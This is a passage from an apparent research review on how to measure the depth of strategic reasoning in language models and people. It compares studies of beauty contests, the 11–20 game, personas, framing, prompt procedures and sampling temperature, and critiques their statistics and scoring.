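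They tested this with a version of the 11–20 game in which players who make the same request each receive 10 extra. The best response to 11 is then 11 instead of 20, so the levels no longer repeat. They sorted students in Barcelona into two groups, by field of study or by a test score, and told them which group their opponent came from. Both groups made lower requests against mathematics and science students than against humanities students, and lower requests against high scorers than against low scorers. Requests also fell when the bonus for undercutting rose from 20 to 80.

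The effect of the bonus is harder to interpret as deeper thought. Leaving ties aside, asking for 15 instead of 20 gives up 5 for a chance at the bonus. With a bonus of 20, this is worthwhile if the opponent has more than a 25% chance of asking for 16. With a bonus of 80, the chance only has to be above about 6%. A student who was unsure about the opponent could therefore ask for less when the bonus is larger without thinking any further.

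Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, changed players' understanding of the game but kept their opponents the same. After a first set of games, they taught 80 students how the chain of best responses leads to a request of 11, without telling them how people usually play. The students then faced opponents who had not had the tutorial. If a student's earlier request had depended only on beliefs about the opponent, the student should have made the same request after the tutorial.

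| Students | Opponents | Average change in request after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Science or high score | same group | −0.71 |
| Science or high score | humanities or low score | no significant change |
| Humanities or low score | same group | −0.85 |
| Humanities or low score | science or high score | −1.92 |

Limited reasoning capacity had held back many students, especially those who faced opponents they considered stronger. The stronger group's requests against the weaker group hardly changed, which suggests that beliefs about opponents had determined them. Those beliefs still mattered after the tutorial, since students in the stronger group asked for about 1 more against the weaker group than against their own. The method has a weakness, because a lesson that ends at 11 may also lead students to think the experimenter wants low numbers.

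Beliefs about an opponent include beliefs about what that opponent expects. If researchers raise one player's bonus, for example, that player may expect the opponent to anticipate a deeper choice. Alaoui and Penta avoid this by matching the player against a number chosen by someone who was playing a third person for the lower bonus. The graduate students in Agranov and colleagues' experiment had likewise played only among themselves, so they could not have been responding to the undergraduates.

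Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland instead distinguish a limit on ability from a limit on belief in other people's rationality. As Alaoui and Penta explain, Friedenberg and colleagues count a player as reasoning about a payoff if the player's choice responds to it, whether or not the response is rational. In Kneeland's ring games, a player might respond to a change in payoffs several links away, but not in the way they would if they trusted everyone in between to be rational. That player has noticed the distant payoffs, so they have not reached the limit of their ability. In Kneeland's data, Friedenberg and colleagues found a significant gap between how far subjects' reasoning reached and how far they relied on others being rational. Scores based only on rational choices therefore understate how far some people can reason.

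### Telling a language model who its opponents are

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, varied the opponents in beauty contests for language models. They recreated 16 conditions from five human experiments and collected 50 answers per condition from each of five models of 2024. The prompt described the opponents as one of the following:

- undergraduates in general, or first-year economics students
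- the audience of an economics or psychology conference, or of a game theory conference
- people with high or low scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz whose intuitive answers are wrong
- people feeling anger, sadness or neither

The most useful comparison is between economics students and game theorists, because the real groups' averages are known. In contests with 18 players and p = 2/3, the students averaged 29.31 and the game theorists 18.98, so the best guesses against them were about 19.5 and 12.7. The table gives the models' average guesses under the original prompt and under another that presented the game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot.

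| Player | Students | Game theorists | Students, TV show | Game theorists, TV show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Best guess* | 19.5 | 12.7 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.8 | 7.4 | 21.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.5 | 2.7 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.7 | 5.9 | 26.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.6 | 4.1 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.8 | 37.8 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The models guessed lower against game theorists, as they should, but most adjusted too much. The best guess falls by about 7, but under the original prompt every model except Llama lowered its guess by 11 to 19. These models seem to have expected game theorists to play much closer to equilibrium than the real audience did. A depth score would count this mistake as extra steps of reasoning.

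The results for Llama and GPT-4o mini differ too much between versions of the paper to interpret. The averages for the original prompt come from an earlier version, in which Llama guesses higher than all the other models. In the revised version, which added the television show, Llama guesses lower than the others even under the original prompt. GPT-4o mini guesses higher than the real game theorists did, which contradicts its earlier average of 4.1.

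In the earlier version of this study, Gemini's guesses averaged 9.8 in the contest against Nagel's undergraduates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 17.8, GPT-4o mini's 18.0, GPT-4o's 21.2 and Llama's 35.7. Saying that models guessed about 18 where people guessed 37 therefore describes only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini in this one condition. Alekseenko and colleagues interpret low guesses as a sign of sophistication, but the best guess against those undergraduates was 24.5. GPT-4o came closest to it, and Gemini, which guessed lowest, was the furthest away.

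These results can't separate the model's belief about its opponents from its own capacity, because the prompt also told the model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. For example, when the prompt described the opponents as game theorists, it described the model as one too. Some guesses look more like role-play than predictions of what the opponents would do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 41.9 when all players were described as having low reflection scores. That would be the best guess only if the others averaged about 63, and even random players average only 50. In one explanation, Claude wrote that, as someone with a low score, it tended to go with its first instinct.

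Alekseenko and colleagues also included two-player contests, where choosing 0 can't lose, so the opponent's description should make no difference. Yet in the earlier version, every model except Llama averaged between 21 and 26 against a student and between 10 and 15 against someone from a conference audience. In the revised version, no answer included the explanation that 0 is best whatever the opponent does. These results are better evidence of a limit in the models' reasoning than any from the larger groups, although a model told that it has a first-year student's skills may also have been playing that role.

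### Learning about an opponent from past moves

Zhang and Sarkar instead let the models look up 30 of the opponent's past choices, so the models had to form their own belief about the opponent rather than take it from a description. The prompt included no information about levels or how the opponent reasoned. The past choices came from a quantal response formula, so the opponent was most likely to choose the action for its level but sometimes chose another.

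The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the lowest noise level and, in brackets, the percentage that were correct or one level off. An answer counts as correct if it is the best response to the action for the opponent's level. The last row gives the approximate score, calculated from the sampling formula, of a player who always chooses the action with the highest average payoff.

| Player | Modified 11–20 | Ring 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand |
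|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0 (81.0) | 61.1 (61.1) | 14.0 (86.0) | 2.0 (6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 80.5 (90.5) | 55.0 (56.1) | 18.0 (89.5) | 0.5 (0.5) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.0 (90.0) | 65.6 (71.1) | 14.0 (77.5) | 2.5 (4.0) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 90.5 (90.5) | 64.4 (64.4) | 10.0 (80.0) | 1.0 (1.0) |
| *Highest average payoff* | 80 (90) | 44 (44) | 10 (90) | 0 (0) |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that having to infer the opponent's level sharply reduces accuracy in some games. The last row suggests another explanation for the two lowest sets of scores. In the auction, a level-5 opponent bids 5 about 63% of the time, 6 about 23% and 7 about 9%. A bid of 6, which counts as correct, earns about 3.0 on average, but a bid of 7 earns about 3.9 because it also beats the opponent's bids of 6. Against opponents at every level from 1 to 8, the most profitable bid is one level deeper than the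 one that counts as correct.

The scoring penalises a good reply even more in the Nash demand game. A level-5 opponent demands 15 about half the time and usually demands a little less otherwise. The "correct" demand of 14 earns about 5.5 on average, while a demand of 12 earns about 8.4 but is scored as two levels too deep. A player who understood the opponent perfectly and maximised average payoff would score close to zero, and all four models did score close to zero.

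Similar scores don't prove that the models calculated average payoffs. In Ring 11–20, they gave the "correct" answer more often than a player who maximised average payoff would have. This suggests that they often responded to the opponent's most common request even when requesting a safe 20 would have paid more on average. But the low scores in the auction and the Nash demand game are not good evidence that the models misjudged their opponents. A fairer test would score each answer by its average payoff against the 30 choices the model saw.

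### Does it help to spell out the opponent's view?

Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether each chain of thought described the opponent as reasoning about the model's choice, for instance by stating that the opponent expected the model to pick a certain number. All four models were more accurate in trials where it did. The overall figures are weighted averages of the other columns.

| Model | Trials with such a statement | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Overall accuracy |
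|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 40.3% | 19.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 28.3% | 29.6% | 12.4% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.3% | 20.6% | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65.7% | 21.4% | 10.4% | 17.6% |

This is a correlation, because the models' own output determined which trials contained the statement. The overall accuracies are so low that they must include the noisier histories. A clear history could make a model more likely both to identify a strategy behind the opponent's moves and to answer correctly, even if writing about the opponent's view did not improve accuracy. Differences between the games could have the same effect.

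Comparing the models also gives little evidence that such statements help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the fewest and had the highest overall accuracy, although Zhang and Sarkar write that the better models make more of them. Researchers could test the effect by asking a model to describe the opponent's view in a randomly chosen half of the trials, then comparing accuracy between the two halves within each game and noise level.

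### How to separate capacity from belief

To separate a model's reasoning limit from its belief about opponents, a study should measure what the model expects its opponents to do, whether its action is a good response to that expectation, and what it does against an opponent whose behaviour is known.

The expectation should be a set of probabilities, or in the beauty contest at least a predicted average, because the auction shows that a single most likely action is not enough. Asking for a prediction may itself change the later choice, so researchers should also run sessions that ask only for the choice. Some mismatch between predictions and choices would be normal. Agranov and colleagues cite an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker in which people's actions were inconsistent with their stated beliefs up to 40% of the time.

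Playing against computers known to choose at random shows only whether a model can take one step. To measure capacity beyond that, researchers need opponents that follow a stated rule to a stated level, as in Zhang and Sarkar's other condition, so that the model has to work out their action itself. Suppose a model guesses 22 in a beauty contest against students, and researchers also have it play against programs it knows are at level 4. Those programs guess 9.9, so the model's best guess is 6.6.

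| Average predicted for the students | Guess against students | Guess against level-4 programs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 22 | 6.6 | belief limits the guess against students |
| 33 | 22 | 22 | the model may be unable to follow the rule that far |
| 10 | 22 | 6.6 | the guess against students does not follow from the prediction |

The description of the model itself should stay the same in all of these prompts, so that only the opponents change.

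Researchers could also adapt the tutorial method by giving a language model the same prompt in separate sessions, with and without an explanation of repeated best responses, against the same opponents. If the explanation changes the model's guess against students but not the average it predicts, the model probably had not worked out its best response without it. A control text of the same length, with similar numbers but no explanation, would help show whether the model used the lesson or just copied its low numbers.

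## Do personas and framing change the depth or only the answer?

A prompt can describe the player as well as the opponents. Suppose a model names 33 in a beauty contest with p = 2/3, but names 22 once the prompt says that it is a professor of game theory. Its estimated depth has risen from one step to two, for any of these reasons:

- The description led the model to work through another step.
- The model assumed that a professor would be playing against other professors, and expected lower numbers from them.
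- The model gave the kind of answer it associates with professors, without working through any steps.

When a change to the prompt changes a model's answer, the likely explanation depends on the kind of change. A persona gives the model a character to play, so the model may imitate how that character would answer. A frame rewords the game without changing the payoffs, for instance by calling it a competition, and this may change the model's predictions of other players' moves. A prompt can also lay out a procedure, such as predicting each opponent's move before choosing. The model then does more computation, but the researcher has decided how much.

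### Demographic personas

Jia and colleagues gave models personas that combined ten traits, including age, sex, education, religion and politics. They used regressions to estimate how much each trait changed reasoning depth, τ, in each model. They report that a female persona raised depth in several models, by 0.27 steps for GPT-4o, 0.19 for Granite 3.1 MoE and 0.15 for Claude 3 Opus. None of these three effects remained significant when the prompt also asked for a chain of thought.

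The regressions estimate 484 effects, one for each of 22 traits in each of 22 models. Jia and colleagues mark 30 of them as significant at the 5% level, but about 24 would pass by chance if personas had no effect. At the 1% level, 5 pass, which is also about the number expected by chance. The text and the table sometimes disagree. According to the text, homosexual and bisexual personas raised depth in GPT-4o and GLM-4, but all four estimates in the table are negative and none is significant.

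Even a real effect would be weak evidence of deeper reasoning. The prompt asked the model to consider the person's "risk preferences and decision-making processes", so it asked for imitation. It also told the model to answer without showing any thinking, so ordinary models could not write out extra steps.

Imitating someone's attitude to risk can change τ by itself. In the baseline cooperation game, the risky row pays 8 or 0 and the safe row pays 7 or 5. Against a random opponent, the safe row pays 6 on average and the risky row pays 4, so players above step 0 prefer the safe row. A persona that made the model more cautious would therefore raise its τ. In the high-payoff version, the risky row pays 20 or 0 and players above step 0 prefer it instead, so the same caution would lower τ.

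### Students and professors

Game-theory training ought to affect depth. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) had each model play 15 two-player beauty contests as a first-year student with no knowledge of game theory and 15 as a professor with expert knowledge of it. The human averages come from an earlier experiment with students and with professionals.

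| Player | Average guess, no profile | As student | As professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 28.9 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Humans | – | 35.6 | 27.7 |

Both models guessed lower when playing professors than when playing students. Counted from 50, the difference was 0.3 steps for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.7 for GPT-4o. The difference between the models was larger, at 1.8 steps when both played students.

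However, a lower guess is a poor sign of expertise in this game, because 0 can't lose against a single opponent. About 36% of the human professionals and 10% of the students chose 0. The professor profile moved the models' guesses in the expected direction, but even with that profile, neither model ever chose 0, the solution an expert should find. This is consistent with imitation, although the profile may also have led the models to predict a stronger opponent.

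The models also reported how many layers of belief their own reasoning contained. They reported about half a layer more when playing professors than when playing students. They may have reasoned further as professors, but a model playing a professor would probably also write like one, which could raise the count. The difference in counts between the two models did not match the difference in their guesses. When playing a student, GPT-4o reported 1.8 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku reported 2.0, although GPT-4o's guesses were much lower.

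A second study of the two-player contest, *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), varied the player profile in the prompt, using either no profile, a short role as an expert or a novice, or a full biography. Half of the prompts also had the model answer three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is, and what a person like that should do. The table shows how many times out of 100 Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose 0. Humans chose it 23% of the time.

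| Prompt | No profile | Short role | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the questions | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| With the questions | 52 | 10 | 11 |

The questions helped most when the prompt gave the model no character. Asking what kind of situation it was in may have led the model to infer that choosing 0 can't lose. Answers to these prompts were also longer, about 311 tokens compared with 189 (averages that seem to include Claude 3.5 Haiku), so extra computation could plausibly explain the gain. Adding a character removed most of the gain. The figures for roles and biographies combine experts and novices, but even if experts were half of the players and gave all the zeros, only about 20% of experts would have chosen 0.

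Trencsenyi and colleagues also had the model predict the opponent's guess in a separate step before choosing its own. With the questions but no profile, this cut the number of 0 guesses from 52 to 8. The extra step may have made the model less likely to use the simpler argument that 0 is safe whatever the opponent does.

A model given a persona can also match people's average depth without reproducing their answers. With a biography, the three questions and the separate prediction step, Claude 3.5 Haiku's average depth was within 0.02 steps of the human average, but its guesses were distributed less like people's than with the prediction step alone.

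### Personas built from level-k theory

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) wrote personas that state a depth directly, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." Most of the prompts also explained what a level is. They collected GPT-4o's answers to ten such prompts in the 11–20 game, then found the mixture of prompts that best matched the requests of Arad and Rubinstein's students. The best mixture gave 47% of the weight to the prompt quoted above and 34% to one that ranged from level 0 to level 5. Most of the rest went to prompts for picking low numbers at random and for level 0.

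They then tested the same mixture on two variants that Arad and Rubinstein had also run with people. In the costless variant, every request below 20 pays 17 plus any bonus, so undercutting further costs nothing extra. In the cycle variant, a player who asks for 20 also earns the bonus if the opponent asks for 11. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human and model answers, which measures how poorly one distribution predicts another and is 0 for a perfect match. The middle column is calculated from the published human choices, using natural logarithms.

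| Game | GPT-4o without instructions | Every request equally likely | Fitted level-k prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, used for fitting | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Costless | 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Cycle | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.28 |

Without instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of its answers to the basic game, so almost any spread of answers would have matched people better. Variety alone could therefore explain most of the improvement in that game. The variants give better evidence, because the fitted prompts did much better on them than equal probabilities did.

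Manning and Horton compared these prompts with personas unrelated to strategic reasoning. When they fitted a set of historical figures to the basic game, 89% of the weight went to Julius Caesar and 10% to Confucius, and the match was still poor. A mixture of prompts that each told the model to always pick a particular number matched the students perfectly in the basic game but did worse than uninstructed GPT-4o in both variants. A good fit in one game therefore doesn't show that a persona has captured how people reason.

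The level-k prompts also improved predictions of people's choices in new games. In four games with choices from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, they reduced the divergence between the model's answers and those of 955 online participants by 53 to 73%. The researchers then drew 1,500 games at random from a set of 883,320, which varied in range, payoffs and bonus rule, and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the prompted model assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the actions people chose as uninstructed GPT-4o did, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did.

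GPT-4o could hardly have memorised human answers to these games, so the prompts must have given it something that carries over to new rules, but this may not have been depth of reasoning. The prompts also told the model that it was a human with cognitive biases and that it should reason in writing before answering, while uninstructed GPT-4o received neither instruction. Many of the games, such as those that pay a bonus whenever the two players choose different numbers, also need little strategic thought.

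The study also can't show how deeply GPT-4o reasons by default, because the researchers supplied the levels and chose the weights to match people. To test whether the model follows the stated level, they would have to check that a level-2 prompt produces the level-2 action, but Manning and Horton note that no mechanical method reliably identifies the action for each level across such varied games.

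### Laying out the procedure

In Zhang and colleagues' layered procedure, the setting K controls the number of layers of prediction. At K = 1, the model chooses its move from the rules and past results alone. At K = 2, the program first asks the model to answer in each opponent's place, then gives it those predictions and asks for its own move. At K = 3, each opponent's predicted move is also based on predictions of the other players' moves. With five players, the algorithm as written calls the model once at K = 1, 5 times at K = 2 and 21 times at K = 3.

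In a beauty contest with p = 0.8, the procedure reportedly raised GPT-4's depth from 0.25 to 1.89 at K = 3. If depth 0 is a guess of 50, these depths correspond to guesses of about 47 and 33. K = 1 involves no prediction of opponents, so K = 3 adds two rounds of best response. A depth of 1.89 is therefore close to what the procedure was set up to produce.

The result therefore measures the model together with the procedure. In each call, the model gives one answer based on a set of predictions, and the program links the answers. A model that could take only one step per call could still produce a two-step guess this way. This combined depth is the useful figure for someone building a software agent, but it doesn't show how far GPT-4 would reason without the program.

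Zhang and colleagues compare the model's depth of 1.89 with an average of 1.91 for readers of financial newspapers. The similarity is weak evidence that the model reasoned like those readers, because their average combines people who stopped early with people who reasoned all the way to equilibrium.

The study also lets us compare a persona directly with a procedure, because one of the alternative prompts told GPT-4 it was a game expert. The table shows average results against opponents that used each of the methods tested. In the auction, players bid for water to survive a ten-day drought.

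| Prompt | Beauty contest, rounds won | Auction, days survived | Negotiation, games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 16% | 6.5 | 39% |
| Game expert | 41% | 7.6 | 38% |
| Chain of thought | 42% | 7.4 | 54% |
| K-level procedure (K = 2 in the first two games) | 65% | 9.0 | 59% |

The 42% is the average of the individual results Zhang and colleagues list, although they print the average as 32%. The expert persona helped about as much as a chain of thought in the beauty contest but made no difference in the negotiation. This may be because accounts of the beauty contest associate expertise with low numbers, while the negotiation has no such well-known answer. The procedure did better than the plain question in all three games.

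GPT-4 is several generations old, and these gains may not carry over to current models. Reasoning models can already predict their opponents in their default chain of thought, so an outside program may add less. In the same study, the procedure raised the score for maintaining relationships on a benchmark of social conversations by 1.0 point for Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.3 for the stronger GPT-4o, which hints that stronger models benefit less. However, these scores don't measure depth, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

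### Cooperative and competitive frames

Teo tested framing in a public goods game, using the same Qwen 2.5 models as in the beauty contest. The prompt presented the game in neutral, cooperative or competitive terms. Four players each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each player.

On average, neither the cooperative nor the competitive frame significantly changed how much the models contributed in the first round. But smaller models contributed more under the competitive frame than under the cooperative one, while larger models contributed less, and these opposite effects largely cancelled out in the average. Teo suggests that only the larger models understood what the competitive frame implied.

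Neither result shows a change in depth. In a single round, a player who contributes a token loses 0.6 whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing at level 1 or any higher level. A frame that changes contributions may have changed the model's goal or its expectations about later rounds. The reversal also shows why researchers should test frames separately for each model, since the average across models can be zero even when most of them show real effects.

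### Testing a persona in an unfamiliar game

Researchers could separate deeper reasoning from role-play by testing whether a persona also changes play in a game where the model has no human pattern to copy. Trencsenyi and colleagues partly did this by changing the range of their contest from 0–100 to 100–200. Adding the three questions about situation and character made models less likely to give a valid guess, and a more detailed profile had the same effect in most configurations.

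Changing the range also changed the guess expected at each level, which makes the result harder to interpret. Two-thirds of 150 is 100, so a level-1 player names the lowest number allowed. Multiplying by 2/3 again gives 66.7, which is outside the range, so some of the invalid guesses may have come from models that multiplied a second time. Trencsenyi and colleagues subtracted 100 from the valid guesses and compared them with guesses in the original range, treating a close match as a sign of robustness. But a level-1 guess becomes 0 after the subtraction, compared with 33 in the original game, so a player who reasoned correctly could look inconsistent.

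A better test would use a version of Zhang and Sarkar's Ring 11–20 game with new gaps and bonuses, chosen so that the levels remain distinguishable and the model still can't succeed by extending a pattern. The prompt would state the opponents' rule and level, so that the persona could not change what the model expects of them. Researchers would then compare how the model plays as a game theory expert, as a novice and with no persona.

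| What the expert persona changes | Familiar beauty contest | New ring game, opponents described |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of computation | lower guesses | more correct answers |
| Belief about opponents | lower guesses | no change |
| Imitation of experts | lower guesses | no reliable improvement |

The expert persona is more informative than the novice because a model can't get more answers right just by sounding like an expert when it has no published answers to copy. A drop in accuracy under the novice persona wouldn't show that the model had reasoned less, since it could be making mistakes on purpose to play the role. Another persona, such as a professor of medieval history, would show whether any improvement came from expertise in games or just from a scholarly role.

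If the expert persona improved accuracy, researchers could repeat the test with written reasoning turned off. If the improvement disappeared, that would suggest the persona worked by getting the model to write out more of the calculation.

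## Are repeated samples from one model one player or many?

Suppose a researcher gives a language model the same beauty-contest prompt in 100 separate sessions and gets 60 answers of 33 and 40 answers of 22. On the population reading, each answer comes from a different player, so 60% of the players are at level 1 and 40% are at level 2. On the individual reading, all 100 answers come from one player, who may switch between the two levels at random or may be a level-1 player who sometimes multiplies by 2/3 one extra time.

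The answers fit both readings equally well. If f is the probability of an answer at level 1, the likelihood of the 100 answers is proportional to

f^60 × (1 − f)^40

This is highest at f = 0.6, whether f is the share of players at level 1 or the chance that a single player stops after one step. Adding noise around 33 and 22 changes the formula in the same way in both cases.

But on the population reading, 60% of the players may be unable to take a second step, while on the individual reading, the one player can take two steps, unless the answers of 22 are mistakes. The readings also differ on what an opponent can learn. If each player has a fixed level, an opponent who sees a player name 33 can expect level 1 from that player in the next game, but the first answer doesn't help predict the second if one player picks a level afresh each time.

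Researchers who want to replace human subjects with a model must treat its repeated samples as many players. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) proposed tests in which a model must simulate a representative sample of participants rather than one arbitrary person. The simulations reproduced known findings in three of four experiments. In the fourth, on the wisdom of crowds, some models, including GPT-4, gave more accurate answers than a human crowd would.

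### What a narrow interval leaves out

The 95% interval for the share at level 1 runs from about 50% to 70% with 100 answers, and would run from 59% to 61% with 10,000. The extra answers give a more precise estimate of how this model responds to this prompt at this temperature, but they add no information about other wordings, other versions of the model or other models. Bootstrapping has the same limit, because it only resamples answers to the same prompt.

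*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains why samples from one model are not separate participants. Answers from fresh sessions may be independent draws from the model's output distribution, but they all come from the same parameters and training. Counting them as separate participants overstates the sample size and makes intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and compares it to an experiment in which one person reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations from one participant. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that different language models are not independent of one another either. Testing several models therefore helps less than it seems to.

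The wording of a prompt is a sample from the many wordings a researcher could have used. Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers to each of five wordings and finds that the share at level 1 is 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Pooling all 500 answers gives 60%, with an interval from 56% to 64%. Treating each wording as one observation gives the same average, but the interval runs from 21% to 99%. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces this problem to a 1973 warning by the psychologist Herbert Clark about experiments that test a few words and draw conclusions about all words. It adds that researchers' intuitions about which prompt changes are harmless can be badly wrong.

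Published estimates for the same model can differ considerably between prompts. GPT-4's τ in Kader and Lee's beauty contest fell by about 1.6 when the prompt left out the number of players, although its 95% interval was about 0.2 wide. In the 11–20 game, Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 asked for 19 every time in English but almost always for 20 in Chinese, a difference of one level.

The date of the experiment can matter as much as the wording. Claude 3 Sonnet's average request in the 11–20 game was 19.99 in April 2024, with a 95% interval of only about 19.98 to 20.00 from 1,000 answers. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in October, the average was 19.03, so the model had moved from level 0 to level 1. They describe the changes over time as small, which is true of most of the models but not of Claude 3 Sonnet.

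### Temperature changes the mixture

If the samples were a population, the shares of its levels would depend on a software setting. When a model answers directly with a number, without writing any reasoning first, its probability of giving answer a at temperature T is

P_T(a) = P_1(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b P_1(b)^(1/T)

where P_1 is the probability at a temperature of 1. Suppose the 60–40 split in the example came from a temperature of 1. The same model would then give the following results at other temperatures.

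| Temperature | Share at level 1 | Share at level 2 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1.31 |
| 0.75 | 63% | 37% | 1.37 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 1.45 |

Treating the samples as many players implies that 40% of them lost a step of reasoning because the experimenter changed the temperature, which is implausible. Treating them as one player is more natural, because temperature then changes how consistently that player acts. If the model writes out its reasoning first, temperature affects every word of that reasoning, and the formula no longer gives the final shares.

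Kader and Lee's estimates hardly changed between temperatures of 0.25 and 0.75. The estimate for a model divided as evenly as the one in the example would have shifted visibly, so most of their models probably strongly favored one answer. They could not run this check on o1-preview because OpenAI did not let users set its temperature at the time.

### Do the samples spread out as people do?

A model's answers should at least have the same distribution as people's if they are to stand in for a population. Gao and colleagues compared eight models' answers in the 11–20 game with those of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no answers in common. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.56.

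GPT-4 asked for 19 in all 1,000 sessions. It is much simpler to interpret this as one player who always asks for 19 than as a population of 1,000 people who all do.

GPT-3.5's samples look more like many players. Its requests averaged 15.5 with a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with about 2.0 for the students. But its explanations suggest that much of this variety came from misreading the rules. It justified requests of 12, 15 and 16 by claiming that each would bring the highest possible payoff. GPT-3.5 also requested 19 every time in the costless variant, where undercutting further costs nothing extra. If its sessions had been players who each reasoned a different fixed number of steps, those reasoning more steps should still have requested less.

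Gao and colleagues tried many ways to make the answers more human. The table gives the divergence from the students' choices for the two models tested most. The last row is calculated from the students' published choices.

| Prompt or method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Asked to think step by step | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Told to be a rational player | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Told to be a human player | 0.50 | 0.53 |
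| Rules in Chinese | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Shown examples with requests of 18 to 20 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Shown examples with requests of 11 to 13 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Given Arad and Rubinstein's article to consult | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Trained further on the students' answers | 0.01 (GPT-4o) | 0.03 |
| *Every request equally likely* | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Picking requests at random would have matched the students better than almost everything the researchers tried. Only the two models with further training did clearly better than random choice, and GPT-4 with the article did about as well. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on a large collection of human experiments, scored 0.20. Adding the demographic details of 143 American participants to the prompts did not make the answers more varied.

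The results from prompts with examples show how models can produce new answers without reasoning about an opponent. Gao and colleagues conclude that the models mostly copied the examples, but some averages suggest that they continued the series. Given the examples 11, 12 and 13, GPT-3.5 answered 14 every time. Given 20, 19 and 18, Claude 3 Opus averaged 17.1. The examples explained the reasoning behind 20, 19 and 18, so 17 could also reflect an extra step of reasoning. That explanation doesn't work for 14, which takes one fewer step of reasoning than 13.

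GPT-4o with further training was the only model whose answers did not differ significantly from the students' (p = 0.34). This is weak evidence that it could replace human subjects, because the researchers trained it on the same 108 student choices that they used for the comparison, with reasons reconstructed from descriptions in the article. The result shows that a model can learn to reproduce a known distribution, but not that its answers would vary as people's do in a game without human data. When the researchers collected the model's answers again, its average request had risen from 17.4 to 17.9, further from the students' 17.1.

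### Building a crowd from different settings

If samples from one model are too alike, a researcher can combine samples from several models. Teo's study of Qwen 2.5 gives some idea of how well this works. The full design has 360 combinations of six model sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with five temperatures, three framings, two levels of numerical precision, and two versions of the model. The versions are the base model, which continues a text, and an instruction-tuned model, which has been further trained to follow requests. The study simulated 30 players in the beauty contest and 96 in the public goods game, the same numbers as in the human studies.

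In the beauty contest, the guesses from each size of model clustered at one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several. Teo interprets the wider spread at higher temperatures as noise around a level, not as a mixture of players who reason to different depths. But when a model's guesses cluster at two numbers, they have the same form as the answers in the 60–40 example, and the spread alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

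Guesses fell steadily with size across the models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters at three of the five temperatures. Teo reports a p-value of 0.042, which is the chance that four guesses in random order would fall steadily (1 in 24). But the study has six sizes, and the models with 3 and 32 billion parameters broke the pattern. If a researcher may leave out any two of the six models, about 29% of random orderings contain four guesses that fall steadily. Finding the pattern at three temperatures adds little evidence, because the same four models produced it each time.

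The 3-billion model's results also show that a narrow interval can be misleading. Its guess was about 0.9 when the software stored the parameters with 4 bits each, but 44.5 with 8 bits. Counting from 50, the estimate fell from almost ten steps to 0.3. Collecting more answers at only one precision would not have revealed this change.

Pooling different settings brought the spread of choices close to people's. Relative dispersion, a measure of how widely choices vary, was 0.109 for a single setting, 0.179 for the pooled settings and 0.200 for people. Teo reports these figures alongside results from both games but does not state which game they come from.

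Models and people can have a similar spread but different distributions. Teo measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of model and human contributions in the public goods game. A gap of 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The average gap for each size was between 0.40 and 0.52, but Teo reports no figure for the pooled group. If the dispersion figures also come from this game, where contributions reveal little about depth of reasoning, they may reflect different attitudes to cooperation rather than different depths of reasoning.

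### A test that would separate the readings

The two readings lead to different predictions when a conversation includes more than one game. Suppose a model plays two games in each conversation, and in each game 60% of its answers are at level 1 and 40% at level 2.

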